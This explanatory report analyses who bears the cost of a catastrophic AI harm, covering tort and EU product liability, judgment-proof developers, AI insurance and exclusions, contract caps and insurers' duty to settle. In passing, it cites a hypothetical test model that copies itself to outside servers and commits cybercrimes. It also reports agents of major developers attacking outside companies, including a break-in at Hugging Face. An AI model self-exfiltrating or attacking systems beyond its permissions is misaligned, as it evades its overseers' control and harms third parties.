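# Who pays for a catastrophic AI harm: compulsory insurance, excess judgments and uninsurable losses

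## Why might an AI developer not pay for a catastrophe it caused?

Catastrophic AI harm is very large-scale death, injury or economic loss that an AI system causes or helps to cause. The usual examples are a model that helps terrorists build a biological weapon, one that attackers use against a power grid, and one that escapes its developer's control. The companies most exposed are the "frontier" developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models.

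In most countries, who pays depends first on tort law, under which someone who wrongfully harms another person owes that person money (damages). A developer might not pay for a catastrophe it caused because the victims fail to prove that it is liable, or because they win in court but the company doesn't have the money.

### How a developer becomes liable

To win a negligence claim, the victim has to prove that the developer failed to take the reasonable care it owed and that this failure caused the harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that courts usually judge reasonable care narrowly. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to everyone else on the road.

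*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives the example of a model still in testing that copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. In a negligence suit, the victims would have to name a well-established precaution, show that the developer skipped it, and show that it would have stopped the model. If the developer had taken the same precautions as its competitors, the claim would probably fail, even though the decision to build the model created the danger.

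Strict liability removes the defence of reasonable care. Under the American doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, a person who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger pays for the foreseeable harm that results from the danger itself, however careful they were. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development the same way, because developers are creating powerful systems they do not understand. Victims of an escaped model would then need to prove only that the model was the developer's and that it caused the harm.

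This proposal is disputed. The scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worry that strict liability would hinder innovation, and they want tort law to fill gaps until regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. That holds if the developer also collects the benefits. If much of the benefit goes to other people, a developer that bears all the risk may forgo worthwhile projects, and Weil would use subsidies to correct this.

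Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody was careless. It is unclear whether this rule applies to AI models in the United States. Writing in 2024, Weil considered negligence the only basis for a claim that was clearly available under current law.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), expressly includes software among products. It covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service from 9 December 2026. (Some law-firm summaries still say "after 9 December", wording that was corrected in May 2026.) Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two regimes will run side by side for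 about ten years. Member states must also write the rules into national law, and their progress varies. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Suppose a criminal uses a newly released model to disable a hospital's computers, and patients die. Their families could argue that the model was defective because it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect. Proving this about a neural network is hard. Under the Directive, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the families show that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it, though the developer may rebut the presumption. The criminal's role does not reduce what the developer owes the families, and neither a contract nor national law may cap that amount.

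The same Directive has gaps that would matter a great deal in a catastrophe:

- Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that is not purely professional, and loss of data not used for work. A company that loses a month's trade in a blackout gets nothing from it, though it may still sue under other national rules.
- A developer escapes if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. For a technology whose inner workings researchers only partly understand, that could be a generous defence.
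- A developer also escapes if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. On a plain reading this could leave out the model that escapes during a test.

A separate AI Liability Directive would have covered some of the remaining gaps, but the European Commission withdrew it. Calls for a new law have returned after a series of incidents with AI agents, including some during testing (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*), but the European Parliament is split over the idea (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In the meantime, Italy has adopted Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, which gives anyone harmed by an AI system a rebuttable presumption of causation and a right to sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

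A developer may also avoid paying because all its assets are abroad. A victim who wins at home then depends on a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that liability systems confined to one country are poorly suited to AI supply chains that span several.

### What liability insurance does

Insurance can provide a source of payment besides the developer. First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses, such as a hospital's losses from a computer outage. Third-party insurance, or liability insurance, covers what the policyholder owes to other people. One catastrophe could trigger both. The hospital's insurer would pay the hospital and then seek to recover the money from the developer, which would claim on its own liability insurance.

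A liability policy normally requires the policyholder to pay the first part of each loss, called the retention. The policy limit is the most the insurer has promised to pay, per occurrence or in total for the policy period. Trout gives the example of a technology company with a limit of $5 million per claim, whose data breach affects 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits. If all the lawsuits stem from one underlying error, the insurer owes at most $5 million for all 50 together.

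Large companies usually buy insurance in layers, with each payer covering one band of loss. In a hypothetical case, a developer pays the first $100 million of a loss itself (its retention), one insurer covers the layer from $100 million to $500 million, and another covers the layer from $500 million to $1 billion. If a court awards victims $100 billion, the insurers pay $900 million between them, and the developer owes the remaining $99 billion on top of its retention. How much of that victims receive depends on the developer's assets. Real policies also contain exclusions, and Trout judges the economy largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks.

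### The judgment-proof problem

A person or company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Even a rich company can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. For scale, Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage and that one estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion.

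When a company cannot pay for all the harm it causes, Friedman writes, victims go partly unpaid and companies take too little care. Companies take too little care because they cannot lose more than they have, so harm beyond that point costs them nothing extra. Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the system kills one million people or two million.

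Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and the developer is deciding whether to spend $200 million a year on a precaution that would halve that chance. The developer has $20 billion to lose. Assume for now that a court would certainly hold it liable.

| Expected yearly loss | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| To society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
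| To the developer | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |

A $200 million precaution that avoids $500 million of expected loss would leave society $300 million better off. But it would save the developer only $100 million, so the developer does not buy it. If the catastrophe then happens, the victims collect at most 20% of their losses from the company.

Let *d* be the amount by which a precaution lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe, *c* the precaution's cost, *H* the harm from a catastrophe, and *A* the most the developer can lose. Society gains from the precaution when *c* is less than *d* × *H*, but if *A* is smaller than *H*, the developer gains only when *c* is less than *d* × *A*. With *d* at 0.5% and *c* at $200 million, the developer must have more than $40 billion at stake to gain from the precaution.

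Doubt about liability makes this worse. If victims have only an even chance of winning in court, the developer discounts its expected loss by a further half, and the threshold rises to $80 billion. A company with plenty of money can therefore still behave as if it were judgment-proof, because it would be held liable for negligence only some of the time.

Economists have found one effect that encourages a judgment-proof company to take more care. If a catastrophe came, the company would lose the money it spent on precautions to victims anyway, so precautions effectively cost it slightly less than their price. Trout's literature review notes that this effect fades when accidents are rare. In the example, it is worth about $1 million against a bill of $200 million. The empirical studies of environmental liability that Trout cites support the main effect, finding that companies with limited assets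 take less care.

Weil would address this problem with punitive damages, which are awards above the victim's actual loss. Courts would impose them for near misses, which developers can still pay for. Suppose an AI system harms 100 people in a drug trial, causing each a $100,000 loss, in a way that reveals a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic loss is $2 billion, so each victim would receive an extra $20 million. Weil concedes that American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards that are many times the actual loss. The scheme also needs near misses to be far more common than catastrophes, and nobody knows whether they will be.

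### Are the largest developers too rich for this to matter?

A figure of $20 billion looks low for a frontier developer. In 2025 Trout asked whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt one, using valuations of about $60 billion for Anthropic and $300 billion for OpenAI. He found it plausible for many of the start-ups but very implausible for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. The start-up valuations are now out of date. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a value of around $1.5 trillion and raised more than $107 billion. That value includes stock options and similar claims on shares; Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* gives about $1.1 trillion without them. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in its last completed funding round and is seeking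 to raise money at $1.25 trillion. On these valuations, both companies are far above the $40 billion threshold and also above the full $100 billion of harm.

A developer with a high market value may still be unable to pay for a catastrophe, because that value is the price investors put on its future profits, not cash it holds. A catastrophe would lower the profits investors expect, since customers may leave and regulators may order the model off the market. Trout adds that much of a start-up's worth lies in its staff and know-how, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and that investors who would normally put in more money might instead rush to get out.

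AI developers' valuations have moved considerably without any catastrophe. Anthropic's shares opened at a value above $2 trillion for the company and closed the same day at about $1.75 trillion, according to sofokleous10.gr's *Anthropic* (2026). By 1 December its value was about $1.4 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, although three days later onvista's *OpenAI* (2026) put it at just over $1.6 trillion. OpenAI has cut its target valuation from $1.4 trillion and was still struggling to raise $20 billion. Much of the money the companies do have is also already committed. OpenAI has $130 billion of liquid funds and $750 billion of payment obligations up to 2030, according to an investor's column on onvista that deserves some caution.

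A company worth $1.4 trillion could in principle cover $100 billion of harm unless it lost about 93% of its value. A 64% fall would leave it unable to cover $500 billion, and harm on the scale of the pandemic would exceed its value even without a fall. In 2025 it looked clear that the two richest start-ups could not cover $100 billion of harm, but that is now arguable. The shortfall is still clear for smaller developers and for larger catastrophes.

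High valuations weaken the claim that developers have too little at stake to be careful, but they do little to answer the claim that victims would go unpaid. If a catastrophe wipes out a trillion dollars of market value, the shareholders lose that trillion, and they had strong reason to fear losing it, but the victims cannot collect it. Trout reaches a related view by a different argument. He thinks that overconfidence and the race for market share distort developers' choices at least as much as limited assets do.

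### The five possible payers

Someone else bears whatever the developer does not pay. If the developer with $20 billion to lose also has the $900 million of insurance from the earlier example, it pays $20 billion of the $100 billion and its insurers pay $900 million. Others bear the remaining $79.1 billion.

Other developers could owe part of the loss, but only if a legislature requires it. Friedman proposes that the rest of the industry should cover what the responsible firm cannot. The state could also pay, under a promise made beforehand or through emergency relief afterwards, in which case taxpayers bear the loss. The European Directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people whose defendant is insolvent. Victims are the only one of the five possible payers who bear losses without a law, contract or court order,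 and they bear whatever the others do not cover, minus what their own first-party insurance reimburses.

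## What insurance do AI developers have now?

The developer in the earlier example had $900 million of liability insurance, about three times the highest amount reported for a real developer. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, bought with help from the broker Aon. One of the newspaper's sources said the true amount was significantly lower, according to Dey (2025), who summarised the story for Reuters. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI could owe. No newer figure seems to be public.

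OpenAI probably has more insurance than the $300 million. AI companies also hold the usual corporate policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Those policies might pay for some AI harms, but insurers have started to rewrite them.

### Why the largest developers mostly insure themselves

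In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it for pirating books. S&P Global puts the number of books at half a million, which works out to about $3,000 each. EconoFact calls this the largest copyright settlement in history. It is five times the most that OpenAI's reported cover could pay, even though the dispute involved no physical injury.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both considered paying claims with investors' money, the Financial Times reported, and Anthropic was already using some of its own funds. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by its policyholder. A captive can pass some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers, but otherwise its money is the developer's own. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore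 describes a captive as a partition of the balance sheet. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI systems, sponsored that research. A captive might still help victims a little, because the developer can't easily spend that money on chips.

AI developers have far more money of their own than insurance. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, although it had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. If OpenAI caused $10 billion of harm, its reported AI insurance would pay for at most 3% of it.

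Developers would apparently buy more insurance if they could. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but nobody sells it. The newsletter aicentral reports in *The coverage gap* that Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. OpenAI's reported coverage limit is not far below that.

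Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. It said that any single insurer, and possibly even the whole industry, might lack the capacity to cover the exposure from a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the passage. Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, so the warnings tend toward the worst case, but this one matches what brokers and insurers say.

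Even a small policy is somewhat useful to a developer, because it shows regulators and investors that an insurer has examined the risk and is willing to cover some of it.

### Silent cover

Most of the insurance that would pay for an AI loss today is silent cover, which comes from policies that neither name AI nor exclude it. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers now carry is silent. For example, a cyber policy might pay for a data breach involving an AI tool because it covers data breaches and makes no exception for AI (National Law Review, *The New AI Coverage Fight*). The law firm Jones Day, in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), thinks general liability or product liability insurance would often cover a crash by a self-driving car.

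Silent cover is a problem for both sides because the insurer never charged for the risk and the policyholder may not find out whether it is covered until a claim arrives. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction. CSIS treats the case, which was not about AI, as an example of what happens when a company relies on old policy wording for a new kind of harm.

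The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that concerns about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should grow as it did for cyber risks. They may well be right about everyday losses, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers' willingness to pay small claims is no guide to who would pay for $100 billion of harm.

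Cover is especially uncertain when an AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions on its own, attacks an outside company. The British law firm behind Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) thinks the victim's own cyber policy may well pay, because typical wordings cover unauthorised access to a computer system regardless of who or what gains it. (Many cyber policies now exclude attacks that a state sponsors, which could matter a great deal if the target is a power grid.)

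The company that ran the agent has weaker coverage. Its cyber policy may not cover an attack on somebody else. Its errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in professional services, generally requires an allegation that the company itself did something wrong. Showing that the agent "went rogue" probably won't be enough. If the victim is not a customer, the company may have to rely on its general liability policy, and whether that pays depends on the legal basis of the victim's claim.

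Nobody seems to have tested these arguments yet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their agents had attacked outside companies, but the incidents caused no reported damage, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. No resulting insurance claim appears to be public. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

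### The new exclusions

An exclusion is a clause that removes a type of loss from a policy. Many American insurers take their wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026 ISO has offered three optional exclusions for general liability policies, all of them limited to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
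- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the cover that deals with products a company has sold and work it has finished.

CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 matter most for a catastrophe because they remove cover for death and physical destruction, one of the few areas where older policies still looked dependable. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, published a table of 14 AI risks against eight common types of corporate insurance. The association marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, but listed cover for bodily injury and property damage from AI defects as still available under general and product liability policies.

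According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. Most filed the ISO forms, but some wrote their own. W.R. Berkley's version excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including claims over products that merely incorporate it. AIG, Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway have also filed exclusions.

In April 2026 The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to add AI exclusions. The share of policies that contain an exclusion could be much lower, because insurers with approval may not add one, or may do so only for some customers. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion, and that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically.

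That share will become clearer as companies renew their policies for 2027. A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expected insurers to adopt the exclusions soon, but said that how widely they use them may stay unknown at least until renewals come in. No results from the 2027 renewals seem to be public yet. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, and that most brokers' clients had not checked their cover.

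Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents. But Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told leading insurers that it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes AI exclusions. Marsh has a financial interest in this because it makes money by arranging cover, but it also has enough clients for the threat to matter.

### What an exclusion does to a victim's claim

An exclusion affects whether an insurer helps to pay a developer's victims, but the developer owes them the same amount either way. Suppose a small company sells a home-care robot that runs on a generative model, and the robot badly injures a customer. A court awards the customer $8 million. The company has $2 million of assets and a general liability policy with a $10 million limit and, for simplicity, no retention.

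If the policy doesn't mention AI and the insurer accepts the claim, the customer receives the full $8 million. Some insurers instead set a sublimit, a lower cap for one type of loss. With an AI sublimit of $1 million, the customer receives at most $3 million. With a full exclusion, the customer receives at most $2 million, and probably less, because the company has other creditors and must now pay for its own legal defence, which a liability insurer would normally have covered.

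The same exclusion would make little difference if the defendant were Anthropic or OpenAI. Either could easily pay $8 million itself, and after a $100 billion catastrophe, a $300 million insurance payment would barely reduce what it owed. The new exclusions therefore do the most harm to people injured by smaller AI companies or by ordinary businesses using AI.

Berkley's exclusion applies even when AI use is only alleged, so a victim who mentions AI in a lawsuit might remove the coverage that would have paid the claim. If the defendant is a business that uses AI only incidentally, the victim's lawyer has a reason to leave AI out of the complaint. That is hardly possible in a suit against an AI developer, so a policy with this exclusion would give the developer very little protection.

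### Specialist policies

A few insurers now sell cover that names AI explicitly. CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per policyholder.

| Seller | What it offers | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Pays when a model falls below an agreed level of accuracy | $50 million |
| Armilla AI | Covers underperformance, false or inaccurate output, and regulatory violations | $25 million |
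| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Covers companies that pass its own certification, with outside tests every quarter | $50 million |

Most of these products are better suited to companies that use AI than to frontier developers. Testudo's policy covers medium and large businesses against lawsuits over their use of generative AI. AXA XL sells an addition to its cyber policy that covers data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data), infringement of usage rights and breaches of the European Union's AI Act. Only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models can buy it, which excludes businesses that rely on ChatGPT.

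A developer would need 20 policies of $50 million each to reach $1 billion of cover, and 2,000 to reach $100 billion. These policies also mostly cover business errors. Munich Re, for instance, insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool, which is very different from insuring a developer against a regional blackout.

### Contracts that limit what customers can recover

Developers also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid it in the previous 12 months. CSIS reports that Anthropic and other model providers offer comparable terms, and that even large customers often accept them because so few companies sell frontier models. The main exception is for intellectual property claims, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover for their customers.

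If a hospital pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and loses $30 million when the model corrupts its records, it can recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI under the standard terms. The hospital's own insurer might pay the $30 million, but the same cap would usually apply if that insurer then sued OpenAI. Under general insurance law, an insurer that sues in its policyholder's place usually has only the rights the policyholder had.

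The cap does not bind people outside the contract. A patient injured because of the corrupted records never agreed to OpenAI's business terms. As CSIS correctly says, such people have no contractual claim against the developer, but they can sue in tort for the full loss. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, had no contract with OpenAI either, so no such cap would limit any claim it made. Outsiders still have to prove liability, and American courts often reject negligence claims from strangers who suffered only financial loss.

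The contract's cap on OpenAI's liability can matter even when the victim didn't sign the contract, because an injured patient may find it easier to sue the hospital. If the hospital has to pay $5 million, it can recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI under the contract, and the hospital or its insurer bears the other $4.8 million. If the hospital's policy excludes AI and the hospital cannot pay, the patient's best remaining option is to sue OpenAI directly.

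## When must an insurer pay more than its policy limit?

Under American law, a liability insurer that refuses a reasonable offer to settle within its policy limit may owe the whole award if a court then awards the victim more than the limit. Lawyers call such an award an excess judgment, and the insurer's obligation to accept a reasonable offer the duty to settle. No court seems to have applied this duty to a claim against an AI developer, so its effect there has to be inferred from older cases, mostly about road accidents.

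### Why an insurer might refuse a good offer

American liability policies typically let the insurer run the policyholder's defence and decide whether to settle. This gives the insurer a reason to risk a trial, because if it loses, it pays no more than the limit and the policyholder owes the rest.

Suppose an AI developer has a policy with a $100 million limit and no retention. A victim offers to settle for $100 million. At trial, there is a 60% chance of a $1 billion judgment and a 40% chance that the developer owes nothing.

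| Insurer's choice | Expected cost to the insurer | Expected cost to the developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Go to trial, with no duty to settle | $60 million | $540 million | $600 million |
| Go to trial and bear any excess | $600 million | $0 | $600 million |

Without a duty to settle, the insurer expects to save $40 million by going to trial, so it refuses the offer and leaves the developer with an expected loss of $540 million. If the insurer must also pay any part of the judgment above the policy limit, its expected cost at trial is $600 million, so it settles.

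Let *S* be the settlement offer, *L* the policy limit, *J* a possible judgment larger than the limit, and *p* the chance of that judgment. Leaving legal costs aside, an insurer with no duty to settle gains from accepting only when *S* is less than *p* × *L*. Suppose the limit is $100 million, the possible judgment is $1 billion, and the victim offers to settle for the full limit. Without the duty, the insurer expects to save money by going to trial unless defeat is certain. Even with a 99% chance of losing, it would expect to save $1 million. Under the duty, it gains from accepting when *S* is less than *p* × *J*, which here means any chance of losing above 10%.

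Some victims might offer to settle a claim worth $600 million in expectation for $100 million because they need the money soon or doubt that the defendant could pay more. Others may want the insurer to refuse, because a refusal can remove the policy limit. Insurers complain that lawyers deliberately provoke refusals with vague offers and very short deadlines, and some states now specify by statute what a time-limited offer must contain.

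A victim has much less reason to make such an offer when the developer is rich. Someone with a strong $10 billion claim against OpenAI would not settle for its reported $300 million of AI cover when the company has billions of its own. The duty is more likely to matter for a smaller AI company whose insurance is most of what a victim could collect.

### How the courts developed the duty

One of the best-known early cases is the Texas Supreme Court's *G. A. Stowers Furniture Co. v. American Indemnity Co.* (1929). According to the furniture company's petition, one of its trucks broke down on a Houston street in January 1920, and the driver left it without a light. A car ran into it, seriously injuring a passenger, Mamie Bichon. She sued for $20,000 and offered to settle for $4,000. The company's policy limit was $5,000, but its insurer would pay no more than $2,500 to settle. A jury awarded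 her $12,207, and the company paid about $14,100, including interest and costs.

The insurer argued that its contract let it choose between settling and defending. The same contract barred the furniture company from settling except at its own expense. The Texas Commission of Appeals reasoned that an insurer with this much control acts as the policyholder's agent, so it must take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take in managing their own business. If such a person would have accepted the offer in the policyholder's position, the insurer owes damages for refusing it. The state's Supreme Court approved this holding.

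Texas courts have since made the conditions more precise. The policy must cover the claim, the offer must be within the limit and release the policyholder fully, and its terms must be ones a prudent insurer would accept given the risk of an excess judgment.

The California Supreme Court reached a similar result through contract law in *Comunale v. Traders & General Ins. Co.* (1958). Percy Sloan hit Mr and Mrs Comunale with a truck in a marked crosswalk. His policy covered $10,000 per injured person, but his insurer refused to defend him because the truck wasn't his. On the second day of the trial, the couple offered to settle for $4,000, which Sloan did not have. The insurer refused to pay, and the jury awarded Mr Comunale $25,000 and his wife $1,250.

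The court held that every insurance contract contains an unwritten promise of good faith, which requires the insurer to settle when there is a great risk of an excess judgment and settling within the limit is the most reasonable course. It reasoned that the limit caps what the insurer owes for performing the contract, not the damages it owes for breaking it. Sloan would have owed nothing if the insurer had settled, so the insurer had to put him in that position by paying the other $15,000.

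The California Supreme Court set out the clearest test in *Crisci v. Security Ins. Co.* (1967). Rosina Crisci owned an apartment building where a stair gave way under a tenant, June DiMare, leaving her hanging 15 feet above the ground. DiMare developed a severe psychosis, and she and her husband sued for $400,000. Crisci was insured for $10,000. The insurer's lawyer and claims manager both believed a jury would award at least $100,000 if it blamed the psychosis on the fall.

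The insurer offered $3,000 for the physical injuries and nothing for the psychosis. It rejected a demand for $10,000 and another for $9,000, of which Crisci offered to pay $2,500. The jury awarded $101,000. The insurer paid its $10,000 limit, and Crisci, an immigrant widow of 70, became destitute and attempted suicide.

To decide whether the insurer had given enough weight to Crisci's interests, the court asked whether a prudent insurer would have accepted the offer if the policy had no limit. When settling costs $10,000 and losing at trial would cost $100,000, such an insurer should settle if the chance of losing is above about 10%. Crisci's insurer acted as if it had no chance of losing, although a psychiatrist had told it that a group of 24 psychiatrists would yield 12 witnesses for each side. The court upheld an award of the $91,000 of the judgment that exceeded the policy limit, plus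 $25,000 for Crisci's mental suffering. The insurer could have settled for $6,500 of its own money but ended up owing $126,000, not counting interest.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, adopted much the same test in its Restatement of the Law of Liability Insurance (2019). When an excess judgment is possible, section 24 requires an insurer to make the settlement decisions that a reasonable insurer would make if it alone had to pay the full potential judgment. Under section 27, an insurer that breaches this duty owes the full damages awarded against the policyholder, whatever the policy limit, plus any other foreseeable harm. Restatements don't bind courts, and insurers opposed this one. Ohio's legislature declared that the Restatement does not represent the state's public policy.

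### How wrong must the refusal be?

In California, a policyholder suing an insurer for refusing a settlement doesn't have to prove dishonesty, fraud or concealment. The court held in *Crisci* that the insurer's fault is failing to accept a reasonable settlement, so the term "bad faith", which lawyers often use for these claims, is misleading there. In practice, California's rule is close to the Texas negligence standard.

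New York makes it harder to hold an insurer liable for more than its limit. In *Pavia v. State Farm* (1993), its highest court required "gross disregard" of the policyholder's interests, meaning a deliberate or reckless failure to treat them as equal to the insurer's own. Strict liability is the opposite extreme: an insurer that refuses any settlement offer within the limit must pay whatever judgment follows, even if the refusal was reasonable.

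Suppose the insurer in the first example refuses the $100 million offer and a court awards $1 billion. The standard then decides who owes the $900 million above the limit:

| Standard | The chance of losing was 5% | The chance was 60%, but the insurer carelessly misjudged it | The chance was 60%, and the insurer knowingly gambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Developer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Gross disregard | Developer | Probably the developer | Insurer |
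| Strict liability | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |

The California Supreme Court was sympathetic to strict liability. It thought the rule would be simple to apply and would stop insurers gambling with their customers' money. It also saw some justice in making an insurer that may profit from refusing to settle bear the losses too. But Crisci won under the existing test, so the court did not decide whether to adopt strict liability.

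In theory, strict liability for judgments above the limit would not force insurers to settle weak claims. If a claim has a 5% chance of producing a $1 billion judgment, the insurer's expected loss at trial is $50 million, so it should still refuse to settle for $100 million. A real insurer might settle anyway if a $1 billion judgment would ruin it. Insurers would also have to charge for the risk of paying above the limit, so a $100 million policy would cost more.

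The choice of standard probably matters more for AI than for road accidents. Insurers have seen enough car crashes to estimate what a jury will do, but nobody knows how likely a jury would be to hold a developer liable for a blackout that its model helped to cause. An insurer could defend a wide range of estimates as reasonable, so under a negligence standard it might avoid paying the excess even after a poor decision not to settle. *Crisci* helps policyholders somewhat by letting courts treat the size of the judgment as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what the claim was worth when the insurer refused.

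### How a victim collects the excess

The insurer owes the duty to settle to its policyholder, and the victim is a stranger to that contract. To collect the excess from the insurer, the victim usually has to take over the policyholder's claim. In the $100 million example, that would happen as follows:

1. The victim offers to release the developer from all liability in return for $100 million.
2. The insurer refuses.
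3. The court awards the victim $1 billion. The insurer pays its $100 million limit, and the developer owes the other $900 million.
4. The developer assigns (legally transfers) its claim against the insurer to the victim. In return, the victim typically promises not to collect the $900 million from the developer.
5. The victim sues the insurer and has to show that it breached its duty to the developer. If the victim wins, the insurer pays the $900 million.

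Sloan's policy barred him from assigning his interest in it without the insurer's consent, but the California Supreme Court held that he could still assign a claim for damages once the insurer had broken the contract. A victim who takes over the claim gets only the rights the policyholder had. In *Johansen* (1975), the same court noted that the victim was before it only as the policyholder's assignee, so it had to examine what the insurer owed the policyholder. If an AI developer had hidden key evidence from its insurer, the insurer could presumably use that against the victim too.

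The parties can negotiate the terms of an assignment. The DiMares took $22,000 from Crisci, a 40% share of her claim to a piece of property, and her claim against the insurer.

A developer with $20 billion could pay the $900 million itself and then sue the insurer. The victim would receive $1 billion either way, and the duty to settle would determine only whether the developer or the insurer bore the cost. The duty brings the victim more money only when the policyholder can't pay.

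It can also take a long time. Sloan's liability became final in August 1950, but the ruling on the excess came in July 1958.

### A full example from Utah

*State Farm Insurance v. Campbell*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2003, arose from a crash in 1981. Curtis Campbell pulled into the oncoming lane of a two-lane highway to pass six vans. Todd Ospital, an oncoming driver, swerved to avoid him, lost control and hit a vehicle driven by Robert Slusher. The crash killed Ospital and permanently disabled Slusher.

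Campbell's policy covered $25,000 per claimant, or $50,000 in total. Slusher and Ospital's estate offered to settle for those amounts. State Farm refused, against the advice of one of its investigators, and told Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe and that they didn't need their own lawyer. The jury found Campbell entirely at fault, and the judgment came to $185,849.

State Farm at first refused to pay the $135,849 above the limit, and its lawyer suggested that the Campbells put their property up for sale. In late 1984 Slusher and the estate agreed not to collect from the Campbells, who agreed in return to sue State Farm using the victims' lawyers. The victims would receive 90% of any award and could veto any settlement. The deal had much the same effect as an assignment, but the Campbells kept the claim in their own names.

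After Campbell lost his appeal in 1989, State Farm paid the entire judgment, including the excess. The trial court first dismissed the Campbells' suit because State Farm had paid the excess, but a higher court revived it. A jury found that State Farm had acted unreasonably in refusing to settle, and a second jury awarded the Campbells $2.6 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the awards to $1 million and $25 million, and the Utah Supreme Court restored the $145 million.

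The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this by six votes to three. It held that punitive damages of 145 times the compensation violated the constitutional guarantee of due process, partly because the Utah courts had punished State Farm for conduct unrelated to the Campbells. The justices set no fixed maximum, but wrote that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be acceptable. They thought an amount close to the $1 million in compensation was probably right. When the case came back, the Utah Supreme Court nevertheless set punitive damages at $9,018,780.75, nine times the compensation, in *Campbell v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company*.

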